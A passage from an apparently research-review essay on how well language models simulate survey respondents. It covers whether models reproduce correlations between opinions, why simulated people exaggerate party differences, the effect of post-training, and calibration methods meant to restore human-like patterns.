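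On the same scale, country accounted for 6% of the variation in people's answers, 9% in Gemini's and 4% in GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini understated the differences between countries and exaggerated the effect of personal values, which accounted for 35% of the variation in its answers and 7% in people's. If it simulated a German and a Hungarian with the same stated values, their answers would tend to be too similar.

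## Do models know which opinions go together?

Language models mostly capture which opinions go together. Given one of a person's opinions, a model usually shifts its prediction of another in the right direction, even when the two subjects have little in common, but the size of the shift is less reliable. A model that can describe the spread of opinion in a public also often can't reproduce that spread when it answers as one member at a time.

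### Predicting one opinion from another

The strongest evidence comes from Ma and Powell, who put 64 statements to 376 Americans. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, only how someone had answered one statement, such as that the government should prioritise climate change, and asked it to choose that person's answer to another, such as that more guns are bad for society. They repeated this for every pair of statements, in both directions and with each of the five possible answers, which took 20,160 prompts. For each of the 2,016 pairs, they correlated the answers they had supplied with the ones GPT-4o predicted.

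These correlations tracked the human ones at *r* = 0.80. Similar wording explains little of this, since the figure was still 0.77 when Ma and Powell kept only the pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning, as measured by a separate text-comparison model.

The researchers found signs that similar wording biased GPT-4o, but the evidence is not clear. The model overrated 64% of the links that were weaker than the wording suggested and underrated 72% of those that were stronger. Any imperfect ranking tends to overrate weak links and underrate strong ones, so this pattern could appear without a bias towards similar wording.

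### Why GPT-4o's correlations were so extreme

Most of the human correlations were weak or moderate, but GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. This looks like the excessive consistency seen in simulated publics, but it comes partly from the method. GPT-4o gave a single best guess each time, so its correlations measure how consistently its guess changed with the answer it was given, not how often the guess would be right.

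Suppose people answer two statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and both sets of answers average 3 and have the same spread. The best estimate of someone's second answer is then 3 + *r* × (first answer − 3). The table rounds this to the nearest available answer.

| True correlation | Best guesses when the first answer is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Correlation between first answers and guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined |
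| 0.3 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0.95 |

A predictor with perfect knowledge of the public would therefore turn a true correlation of 0.3 into one of 0.89.

The same problem limits what we can conclude from the 0.80. A predictor could get the direction of every link right but give no information about strength, with every correlation set to −1 or 1. If the human correlations follow a bell curve centred on zero, that predictor's correlations would still correlate with them at √(2/π), which is also about 0.80. GPT-4o's correlations weren't all at the extremes, so they may have captured some differences in strength too, but the overall match doesn't establish that.

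Ma and Powell also asked GPT-4o the same question repeatedly and asked it for probabilities. They report that neither changed the results much, but give no figures. Accurate probabilities would have brought the correlations down towards the human ones, so some of the exaggeration probably comes from the model itself.

### How strong do models think the links are?

A more direct approach is to ask models to estimate the correlation between answers to two questions. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*, did this for 249 pairs of statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". GPT-4o's estimates were off by 0.14 on average and Claude 3 Opus's by 0.11. Academic psychologists, including graduate students, were off by 0.20, and members of the public by 0.29.

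The models were less good at ranking the pairs. GPT-4o's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.78 and Claude's at 0.80, compared with 0.90 for the psychologists' median estimates. Without medians, the psychologists' figure was 0.70. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that models are good at estimating how large such correlations usually are but worse at identifying which pairs are more strongly correlated. PersonalityMap, a specialised model that two of the authors created, beat both language models on both measures.

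GPT-4o gave moderate figures when asked directly how strong the correlations were, although its guesses about individuals implied correlations near −1 and 1. Personality may be an easier subject than politics, but the comparison suggests that we can't infer a model's estimates of correlation strength from its single best guesses.

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the answers of 816 people in China to 20 questions about the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. The models then predicted each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. Gemini 2.5 Flash closely reproduced the pattern of correlations in people's actual answers (*R*² = 0.92), but made the correlations about 1.42 times as strong. Asking about each item separately gave the same figure. Every other model also exaggerated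 the correlations.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to random error in people's answers, which the models' answers lack. The reliability figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.75 for the people and 0.87 for the models, which would make the models' correlations about 16% stronger (0.87 / 0.75 = 1.16). When Liu and colleagues excluded people who had answered quickly, the human correlations rose by only about 8%.

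The rest of the exaggeration may again come from the best-guess problem. Gemini predicted all nine questionnaires from the same 20 answers, so its predictions left out anything about a person that those answers didn't reveal. Adding noise to a model's predictions weakened the correlations, as Liu and colleagues expected, but noise would weaken them whatever had made them too strong. The models that exaggerated most were also the best at predicting individuals, which fits the earlier point that a model can predict well without simulating people faithfully.

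Simulated surveys about misinformation also get the direction of a correlation right but its strength wrong. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports that people's belief in false claims and their willingness to share them correlated at 0.61 for public health, 0.42 for climate change and 0.34 for politics. In the simulated answers, the correlation was almost perfect.

### Does one opinion help more than demographics?

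Before Ma and Powell's study, *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) tested whether telling a model one of a person's beliefs would help it imitate that person. It used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 claims on topics from the existence of ghosts to the effect of gun laws. A statistical analysis of the correlations between the ratings had sorted the claims into nine clusters, or belief networks.

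The models role-played each respondent using demographic details, including political leaning, and sometimes the respondent's view on one claim. The table shows the average error in points, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero.

| Model | Demographics only | Plus a belief from the same cluster | Plus a belief from another cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
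| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 1.60 | 2.16 |

A belief from the same cluster helped every model. Most of the gain remained when Chuang and colleagues added a reversed version of the same belief, so the models weren't just repeating the rating they had seen.

A belief from another cluster hardly helped the first two models and made the other two worse, Llama clearly so. The analysis had made the clusters as unrelated as possible, so someone's view of ghosts shouldn't help much in predicting their view of gun laws. A good predictor would ignore it, but Llama seems to have used it. These results therefore don't show that models know nothing about links between subjects.

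The gains within clusters were also uneven. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error fell from 2.58 to 1.26 on ghosts and similar claims, but only from 1.41 to 1.34 on partisan politics. The claims in the first group closely resemble each other, so a model could do well on them without capturing much about how people's beliefs are related.

### Predicting particular people

In their third study, Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o a real respondent's answers to three or eight statements and had it predict that person's answer to another. The statements provided were either those most similar in meaning to the one being predicted or dissimilar ones. As a benchmark, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on other respondents' answers to the same statements.

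| Answers supplied | GPT-4o | Trained benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 similar | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 similar | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 dissimilar | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 dissimilar | 41.9% | 45.5% |

Chance was 29.4%, so GPT-4o got about three-quarters of the way from chance to the benchmark without any training on this survey. The dissimilar statements were somewhat easier for it because Ma and Powell had picked the ones that correlated most strongly with the target in the human data.

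For 24 of the 64 targets, the benchmark did better with three dissimilar answers than with three similar ones. GPT-4o also did better with the dissimilar answers on these targets, but it gained only 0.8 percentage points, compared with the benchmark's 3.4.

Accuracy figures like these can make a model look better than it is, since it can often be right just by giving common answers. The problem also affects digital twins, which simulate particular people based on their past answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins with an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 88% of the human test-retest benchmark.

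In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) removed this advantage by subtracting the average human answer to each question, leaving how far each person's answer was from that average. Across four datasets, the models' predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in these differences. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored higher than the language model in all four.

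Random error in people's answers is not the main reason. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, and 61% of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable across the two rounds. The model explained about 5%. A regression on the same background records explained 15%, though it was also trained on other people's answers to the target questions.

The model did much better on politics than on other subjects. Ahn and colleagues looked at stable differences in people's answers that were specific to a question and didn't come from a general tendency to answer high or low. The model recovered about a quarter of this variation on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. The records may simply have contained more information relevant to policy.

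This criticism doesn't apply to Ma and Powell's 0.80. That figure depends on how GPT-4o's guess changed when the supplied answer changed, and knowing the average answer doesn't help with that.

Even within politics, models do best on questions closely linked to party. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), which tested models on a Taiwanese survey, reports accuracies above 60% on subjects such as the parties' competence. Language models correctly predicted respondents' views on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification 23% of the time, compared with 56% for a random forest. The random forest's result shows that the relationship could be learned, so the language models either hadn't learned it or, as the paper suggests, gave noncommittal answers because the subject is sensitive.

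Newer models don't always predict people's answers better than a baseline that only compares the meaning of the text. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) hid some of people's answers to two transport surveys and had models including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna fill them in. Their baseline chose whichever answer was closest in meaning to one the person had already given. The models always beat it on a survey about automated cars. On a survey about light electric vehicles, they did no better than the baseline when they had only 20% of each person's answers, or about four. The models may have seen the automated car data in training, since it is public and the other survey's data isn't.

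### Describing a public and playing its members

A model can describe a group's opinions by stating what percentage would choose each answer, or by producing individual answers that are then counted. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the two methods on questions about politics, global issues and books, for groups including Democrats, women and people from particular countries. It measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the human one.

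GPT-4's error was 0.23 when it stated percentages and 0.28 when it wrote out 30 individual answers. Across five models, writing out answers raised the error by 9% to 44%. Thirty answers drawn at random from the human distribution would still have an error of about 0.12, so chance explains part of these increases, though probably not all of the largest ones. The probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its next word had an error of 0.55, which is worse than the 0.36 from giving every option an equal share.

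The gap is larger when a model plays one person at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 American survey questions. Its error was 0.22 when it described the public's answers directly and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different personas. Matching the personas to the respondents' demographics didn't reduce the error.

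This happened because GPT-4o barely varied its answers. Jang and colleagues repeated combinations of persona and question 50 times, and in 57% of them the model gave the same answer every time. Even when they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 attempts. This probably explains why asking repeatedly made so little difference for Ma and Powell, who used the same model at a setting that made its answers even less random.

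A model can also describe a group accurately but answer differently when playing a member. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that for 37% of World Values Survey questions, the most common answer in a model's description of a group differed from the one it would give when playing a member. The paper also shows that a description can score well by being vague. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-best match for one model's descriptions given without naming any country, because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly.

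These studies look at one question at a time, so they don't test whether a model knows which opinions go together.

### Direction, strength and simulation

In the earlier example of a public whose opinions are loosely linked, a model gets the direction of the link right if it predicts that petrol-tax supporters are more likely than others to want more spending on veterans. It gets the strength right if it puts their chance at 70%. To reproduce the link when simulating supporters' answers, it has to answer yes for 70% of them and no for the rest, instead of giving the more likely answer every time. GPT-4o did well on direction in Ma and Powell's tests and fairly well on strength in Schoenegger and colleagues' tests, but it couldn't produce the right mix of answers in Jang and colleagues' tests.

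Describing a population's answers and simulating them are separate but related abilities. Jang and colleagues found essentially no correlation across questions between how well GPT-4o described the public's answers and how well its personas reproduced them. However, *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models, reports that those that describe a population well also tend to simulate it well. The main exceptions are models trained on records of human behaviour, such as Centaur-70B, which came second at simulating people's answers and last at describing them.

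## Why do simulated people follow the party line?

Simulated people follow the party line mainly because models exaggerate the differences between parties and understate the differences within them. If a model does this on each question separately, that is enough to make opinions on unrelated subjects strongly correlated, even if the model has learned nothing about how those subjects are connected. There is good evidence that models rely too heavily on party labels, and some evidence that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes this worse. Training on text written by politically engaged people may cause the problem, but this is still a conjecture.

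### Gaps between parties and spread within them

The law of total covariance, used earlier to split covariance by persona, can also split it by party. The first part is then the covariance of the party averages, and the second is the average covariance within a party.

Suppose there are two parties of equal size. On each of two questions, the parties' average answers are a distance *g* apart, and the answers within each party have a standard deviation of *s*. Within a party, a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answer to the other, so the second part of the covariance is zero. Each party's average is *g*/2 from the overall average on both questions, so the first part is *g*²/4. The variance of each answer is *g*²/4 + *s*². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

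correlation = *g*² / (*g*² + 4*s*²)

| Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variance of each answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 0.69 |

Widening the gap or shrinking the spread roughly doubles the correlation, and doing both more than triples it. The errors in the last row are close to those that Bang and colleagues measured in Gemma's answers. A model can produce that row's correlation just by exaggerating each party's views on climate policy and, separately, on veterans' care.

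Party averages don't explain all of the excess. Bang and colleagues matched Qwen's answers to the human ones within each party, which corrected both the gap and the spread, but its cross-domain correlations were still too strong. The remaining excess must come from the second part of the covariance. The personas also included people's ideology and how strongly they supported their party, so the model was probably exaggerating differences between strong and weak partisans in the same way.

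### Does less variation raise correlations by itself?

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe simulated employees as both "over-coherent" and "low-variance". The low variance probably doesn't cause the coherence, because reducing a variable's range usually weakens its correlations. Entrance exam scores, for example, predict grades less well among students at a selective university than they would among all applicants, because the admitted students all have high scores.

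To see when less variation would have the opposite effect, suppose each answer is the sum of a part that both questions share, such as a general political leaning, and a part specific to that question. The correlation between the answers is then the shared variance divided by the total variance.

| | Shared variance | Specific variance | Total | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
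| Shared part halves | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Both parts halve | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Specific part shrinks | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The last two publics have equally little variation, but only one has a higher correlation. Less variation therefore raises correlations only if the specific part shrinks more than the shared part. If all variation disappears, there is no correlation to measure. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found such a case with a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. A model trained on the World Values Survey answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 simulated people, although real Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means "never".

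In the European simulations, the shared part seems to have grown while the rest shrank. Suchecki and Florès measured how much variation the 31 facts in each persona produced, relative to the total variation in people's answers. The rest can be roughly estimated from this measure and the share of each model's own variation that the facts explained.

| Source | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
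|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The facts in a persona can affect answers to different questions in different ways, so variation explained by the persona isn't quite the same as shared variation. But the same 31 facts apply to every question, and answers to many of the questions depended on the same few facts about values.

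### Reliance on party labels

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) studied which facts about a person models use to simulate that person's answers. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers answered 30 policy questions as Americans from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 people. The researchers then ran the same regressions on the real and simulated answers to measure how strongly each trait predicted them. They report that the models relied heavily on party on every issue, and that there was much less evidence that the models used other traits accurately.

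The paper is still a draft, with tables on polarisation but little discussion of them. By its measure, 26 of 27 models overstated how polarised Americans are, the median model by 208%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of support for a policy were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the whole public, 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. Exaggerating a party gap has this effect because overstated support in one party partly offsets understated support in the other. A simulated poll can therefore look reasonable overall while its results for both parties are badly wrong.

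Models can also turn a subject that barely divides people by politics into a partisan one. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude models and two Llama models on questions from the General Social Survey. People's political views explained about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in the models' answers. With only about 100 simulated people per question, chance would add a few percentage points to the models' figures, far too few to explain these gaps.

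If political views were the only link between these two subjects, and had a straight-line relation with both, the correlation between the subjects would be about 0.04 among people (√(0.10 × 0.015)) and about 0.68 in a model with the most extreme figures. More capable models were no better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the effect of demographic traits more than the small Llama 3.1 8B did.

Taking facts out of the prompt is a more direct test of what causes the gap. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) did this with GPT-4o mini in a simulated social network. With the full persona, simulated people attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other. The paper reports that only removing the party label changed the gaps. With all the political information gone, 46% of simulated Democrats said they would follow a member of the other party, compared with 33%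 of real people. So the party label causes the exaggeration, but leaving it out makes the simulated people less partisan than real ones.

Party is only one of the cues that models overuse. Suchecki and Florès found that the models tended to rely on whichever fact in the persona was closest in meaning to the question, which in their European personas was often a personal value. When the researchers withheld the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed about half of the variation that the persona had explained. The remaining facts made up for only 14–19% of what those three had contributed.

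### Giving the typical answer

A model will also exaggerate party differences if it gives each person the most likely answer for someone like them, because this widens the gap between parties and removes the variation within them. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support each of two policies. If party is the only link between the two answers, their correlation is 0.04. But if the model gives everyone their party's more common answer, all Democrats support both policies, all Republicans oppose both, and the correlation is 1.

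Bang and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. Making a model favour its most probable answers moved its correlations further from the human ones. But this can't be the whole cause. When they drew answers at random according to the probabilities of their two open models, the party gaps were still too wide, so the probabilities themselves must have exaggerated the gaps.

A related explanation is that models portray members of a group as more alike than they are. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, call this flattening and argue that it probably results from how the models are trained. They tested four models in studies with 3,200 human participants covering 16 demographic identities. They also warn that prompting a model with an identity can treat that identity as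 if it determined what a person thinks.

Flattening explains the narrow spread within parties but not the wide gap between them. Chen and colleagues say that models do the opposite of flattening, but they use the word to mean blurring the differences *between* groups. The two findings are compatible, and together they describe a public split into two parties that are far apart and internally uniform.

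### What the prompt leaves out

A prompt that gives someone's age, race, education and party omits most of what makes that person unusual. This omission alone should make correlations too weak, because answers drawn separately for people with the same description aren't linked. Bang and colleagues tested this with a program that drew every answer independently from the real distribution for the person's party. Its cross-domain correlations were only 0.49 times the human level, and some of that correlation was due to chance.

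Missing information produces excess correlation only if the model fills the gaps with typical answers or exaggerates the facts it has. More information doesn't necessarily fix this, as the European personas with 31 facts show. Ziaei's personas described people's values, trust in others and religion in about 60 words. He estimated that the best single guess from each description would keep about 31% of the spread in people's answers. His most accurate model kept 70–87% in five rich Western countries but only 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Missing details can't explain the results for the three African countries, because the model varied its answers less than the descriptions justified.

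### Before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to be an assistant, usually first from example conversations and then from rewards or preferences between answers. Comparing a model before and after post-training shows whether this stage narrows its answers.

Ziaei compared the base model Llama 3.1 70B with three successive versions from a post-training project called Tulu 3. Each model answered six World Values Survey questions as people in 12 countries. The standard deviation of the base model's answers within a country was 1.22 times the human level. It fell to 0.59 times after the first stage, training on example conversations, and stayed between 0.60 and 0.64 in the later stages. That first stage raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The base model's prompts had the same content but a different format, which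 may account for part of the change.

This shows that the overall spread shrinks, which could weaken correlations as easily as strengthen them. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the gaps between groups. It asked three base models and their post-trained versions 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center. The models answered in their own words as Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. The table shows the average difference between two groups' simulated answers, divided by the difference between the same groups of real people.

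| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.70 | 2.06 |

The base models made the groups too similar, and the post-trained versions made them about twice as different as they should be. The base models were also better at ranking which pairs of groups differ most. This is the closest available evidence on whether base models follow the party line, and it suggests they don't.

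By the earlier formula, a gap of 0.7 with a normal spread would produce a correlation of 0.11 instead of 0.20, and a gap of 2 would produce 0.50. These predictions are rough, because Grief-Albert and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, not averages. They didn't measure correlations between questions, and no published study seems to have done so for matched base and post-trained models. They also used different prompts for the two kinds of model and covered only economic opinions. The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, since the companies with the most capable models don't release their base versions.

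Another comparison supports the same conclusion. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked base and post-trained versions of three models to answer 46 policy questions as a US voter, without describing the voter. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, at least as mixed as the median voter's. The post-trained versions were about as one-sided as strong partisans. This result was exploratory, and one-sided answers don't establish that answers are strongly correlated across many simulated people.

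Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that many reported failures come from asking an assistant to play a role, and that base models are better suited to simulating people. But some of the variety in a base model's answers may be noise. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that base models gave far more invalid answers and were less stable, while post-trained models varied less than people. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models match human answers better on questions where people disagree more, while post-trained models do worse on those questions. But a model that spread its answers almost evenly on every question would also match people better where they disagree more.

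It is unknown why post-training would widen the gaps between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may be playing an assistant who is playing a Democrat, so that the same character plays every persona. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes output less varied. That would explain a narrow spread, but it would widen the gaps only if different groups' answers narrowed towards different positions.

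### Who wrote the training text?

People who write about politics online are probably more engaged than average, and engaged people have more tightly connected opinions. A model trained on their writing could learn what a committed Democrat thinks and apply it to every Democrat. Shor and colleagues mention polarised online text as a possible reason models overestimate how often people's social contacts share their politics, but don't test it.

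The base models are some evidence against this explanation. They are the closest to the training text, so if the text alone were responsible, they should also exaggerate the gaps between groups, but they understated them. Models could still learn the stereotypes from the text, with post-training making the models more likely to use them. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on text from more and less engaged writers, then comparing the correlations in their answers before and after post-training.

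## Can the human pattern be restored?

The human pattern can be partly restored. The best methods bring the correlations in a simulated public much closer to human ones, but most of them do it by supplying information the model lacks, such as real totals, real questionnaires or interviews with people. Asking a model for more variety mostly makes its answers more random.

### More variety or more noise?

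Some remedies need no new data. A researcher can raise the temperature, tell the model that real people often hold mixed views, or start the prompt with a life story. Bang and colleagues tested all three, and each weakened the correlations between unrelated questions. With these changes, however, the test-retest reliability of Qwen's personas was only 33–59% of the human level.

Because Qwen answered each question separately, the usual correction for random error applies. Dividing the ratio of model to human correlations by the ratio of model to human reliability gives a rough estimate of how tightly the personas' settled opinions are linked. The table gives the results for the policy survey as multiples of the human level, after Bang and colleagues matched the totals within each party.

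| Personas | Cross-domain correlations | Reliability | Implied links between settled opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and politics only | 1.21 | 0.52 | 2.3 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Best of five diversity instructions | 1.00 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Life story written from the profile | 1.02 | 0.43 | 2.4 |

The remedies brought the visible correlations close to the human level but left the settled opinions as tightly linked as before. Anthology, which generates the life stories first and matches them to respondents afterwards, is an exception, with an implied figure of only 1.1. But it had the largest correlation error of the remedies, so many of its links must have been too weak or in the wrong places.

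The noise would mislead anyone simulating a survey that interviews the same people twice. Over ten days, real respondents switched sides on an issue 8.1% of the time. With the remedies, Qwen's personas switched 14.9–18.1% of the time, although nothing had happened to change their answers.

The diversity instruction lowered the raw cross-domain correlations by at most about 15%, but it also made supporters of the same party even more alike in every model and survey. On the policy survey, the spread within parties fell from 56% to 47% of the human level for Gemma and from 41% to 33% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

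Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had no more success with prompts in their work survey. Neither an instruction to avoid the known biases nor examples of real employees' complete answers closed the gap with human data.

### Stable differences between people

Suppose the party line contributes 0.8 to the variance of each answer and randomness contributes 0.2. Adding another 1.0 of variance from any source halves the correlation between two questions, but the effect on reliability depends on the source.

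| | Correlation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Add 1.0 of randomness | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Add 1.0 of stable opinion specific to each question | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Bang and colleagues' own method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, aims for the last row. It starts with a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and then takes five steps:

1. **Engagement.** The program randomly makes 25% of personas highly engaged in politics, 35% moderately engaged and 40% barely engaged. The prompt describes this in a sentence or two.
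2. **Values.** It makes each of six values, including tradition, security and achievement, "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to the persona. It draws each value independently, ignoring Schwartz's circle, so a persona is as likely to prize both tradition and self-direction as any other combination.
3. **Departures from the party line.** For each subject, the prompt states whether the persona is more liberal or more conservative than most people who share their politics. Highly engaged personas get no departures. Moderately engaged ones depart on 52% of subjects, but strongly on only about 5%. Barely engaged ones depart on 81%, and strongly on 47%.
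4. **Sharpening.** The program makes each persona favour its likeliest answers by raising every answer's probability to a power of about 6.7 and rescaling. A persona with a 60% chance of saying yes now has a 94% chance.
5. **Calibration.** It adjusts the answers to match human totals within each party, changing as few as possible. If 70% of simulated Democrats support a policy and 60% of real ones do, every simulated Democrat's chance of saying yes falls by a seventh.

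Bang and colleagues give the example of a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate change, and is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. The method draws these details at random, not from the respondent's survey answers, so it doesn't try to imitate particular people.

Calibration restores some randomness to the personas' answers. A persona that always said yes now says no one time in seven. This randomness is why many of the rival methods couldn't reach human reliability, however much Bang and colleagues sharpened them.

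### Results at equal reliability

The table shows each method's correlation error at 90% of human reliability. Fixing reliability at this level prevents a method from lowering its error by answering more randomly. The competing methods use the same sharpening and calibration.

| Survey and model | Two human samples | Latent-Predisposition Personas | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
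| Policy, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The new personas had the lowest error in every comparison, cutting the best rival's excess error over the human samples by 18% to 66%. On the spending survey, the advantage was small enough that it could be due to chance. After correction for random error, the links between Qwen's settled opinions on the policy survey were 1.2 times the human level with the new personas, compared with 2.3 times with ordinary personas.

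Bang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The stable departures reduced the correlation error most. Without them, it rose from 1.68 to 1.85 for Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 for Gemma. Replacing the political details with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error to 2.10, so the improvement didn't come from having a longer prompt. Including the value priorities slightly reduced the error for Qwen but slightly increased it for Gemma.

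Tying the departures to engagement, as Converse's work suggests, slightly increased the error on this survey. It helped on the spending survey, where Qwen's cross-domain correlations were 0.91 of the human level with the full method but 0.58 when every persona had the same tendency to depart.

The departures only work on subjects that the prompt names. In one test, the prompts gave departures for climate, banks and infrastructure but not for veterans' care or taxes. Correlations involving those last two subjects stayed at 1.53 times the human level, almost the same as for ordinary personas (1.55). Naming all five subjects lowered the figure to 1.21. So someone who asks these personas about a subject the prompt didn't name should expect correlations about as far above the human level as those of ordinary personas.

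It also worked less well on the most capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol. When Bang and colleagues calibrated only to overall totals, it reduced the error from 3.91 to 2.47. With party totals, the error was 2.22, worse than the 1.91 from telling the model to be diverse. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each departure to every question on the subject, which made correlations within subjects about twice as strong as in human answers.

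The last test used news stories that framed government spending in different ways. Reading one moved people's support for the relevant kind of spending by only 0.10 standard deviations on average. Support moved by 0.64 among ordinary Qwen personas and by 0.39–0.48 among the new ones. For Gemma, the figures were 0.45 and 0.31–0.38. Even the new personas therefore shifted at least three times as much as people did, which is a serious problem for anyone using them to test political messages.

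### Learning from complete questionnaires

Another approach is to train a model on real people's linked answers. In Huang and colleagues' earlier comparison, a model that answered questions separately usually got the totals right, while one that answered them in order was better at linking the answers. Their method, FullRespondent-LLM, uses a separate model for each job and then combines the results:

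1. The *totals model* trains on single answers. Given someone's background and one question, it estimates the probability of each answer. Averaging these estimates over a population gives the predicted totals.
2. The *questionnaire model* trains on complete questionnaires, with each person's earlier answers in view and the questions in random order. It then writes 16 complete candidate questionnaires for each person to be simulated.
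3. A reweighting step selects some candidates more often than others, so that the totals match the first model's predictions. It never edits an answer within a questionnaire.

In the petrol tax and veterans' care example, suppose the questionnaire model writes 235 candidate questionnaires. Each question gets a yes in 72% of them, but the totals model predicts 50% for each. The program gives every yes a factor of ½ and every no a factor of 1, then multiplies a questionnaire's factors to get its weight.

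| Answers | Candidates | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 140 | ½ × ½ = ¼ | 35 |
| Yes to petrol tax only | 30 | ½ | 15 |
| Yes to veterans' care only | 30 | ½ | 15 |
| No to both | 35 | 1 | 35 |

Half now say yes to each question, and the result is the loosely linked public. The program finds the factors by correcting one question's total, then the other's, and repeating until both totals are right.

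The reweighting preserves the odds ratio, a measure of how strongly the two answers are linked. Among the candidates, the odds of supporting veterans' care are 140 to 30 for people who support the tax and 30 to 35 for people who oppose it, a ratio of 5.4. After reweighting, the odds are 35 to 15 and 15 to 35, and the ratio is still 5.4. The ordinary correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.40 because it also depends on how many people support each policy. Reweighting also keeps any mistakes in how the questionnaire model links opinions. If its candidates showed no link, the result would be the public with unrelated answers, with 25 people in each row.

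### New questions and new countries

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the European Social Survey's 21 questions about Schwartz's ten values. To see how the models handled new questions, they trained them on nine questions covering four values and tested them on the 12 covering the other six. Other tests used countries missing from the training data. The table compares FullRespondent-LLM with a model fine-tuned on single questions. Both use Qwen3.5-9B, and lower figures are better.

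| Test | Method | Error on single questions | Error on combinations of answers | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | Single-question | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.363 |
| | FullRespondent-LLM | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.078 |
| New countries | Single-question | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
| | FullRespondent-LLM | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Both new | Single-question | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
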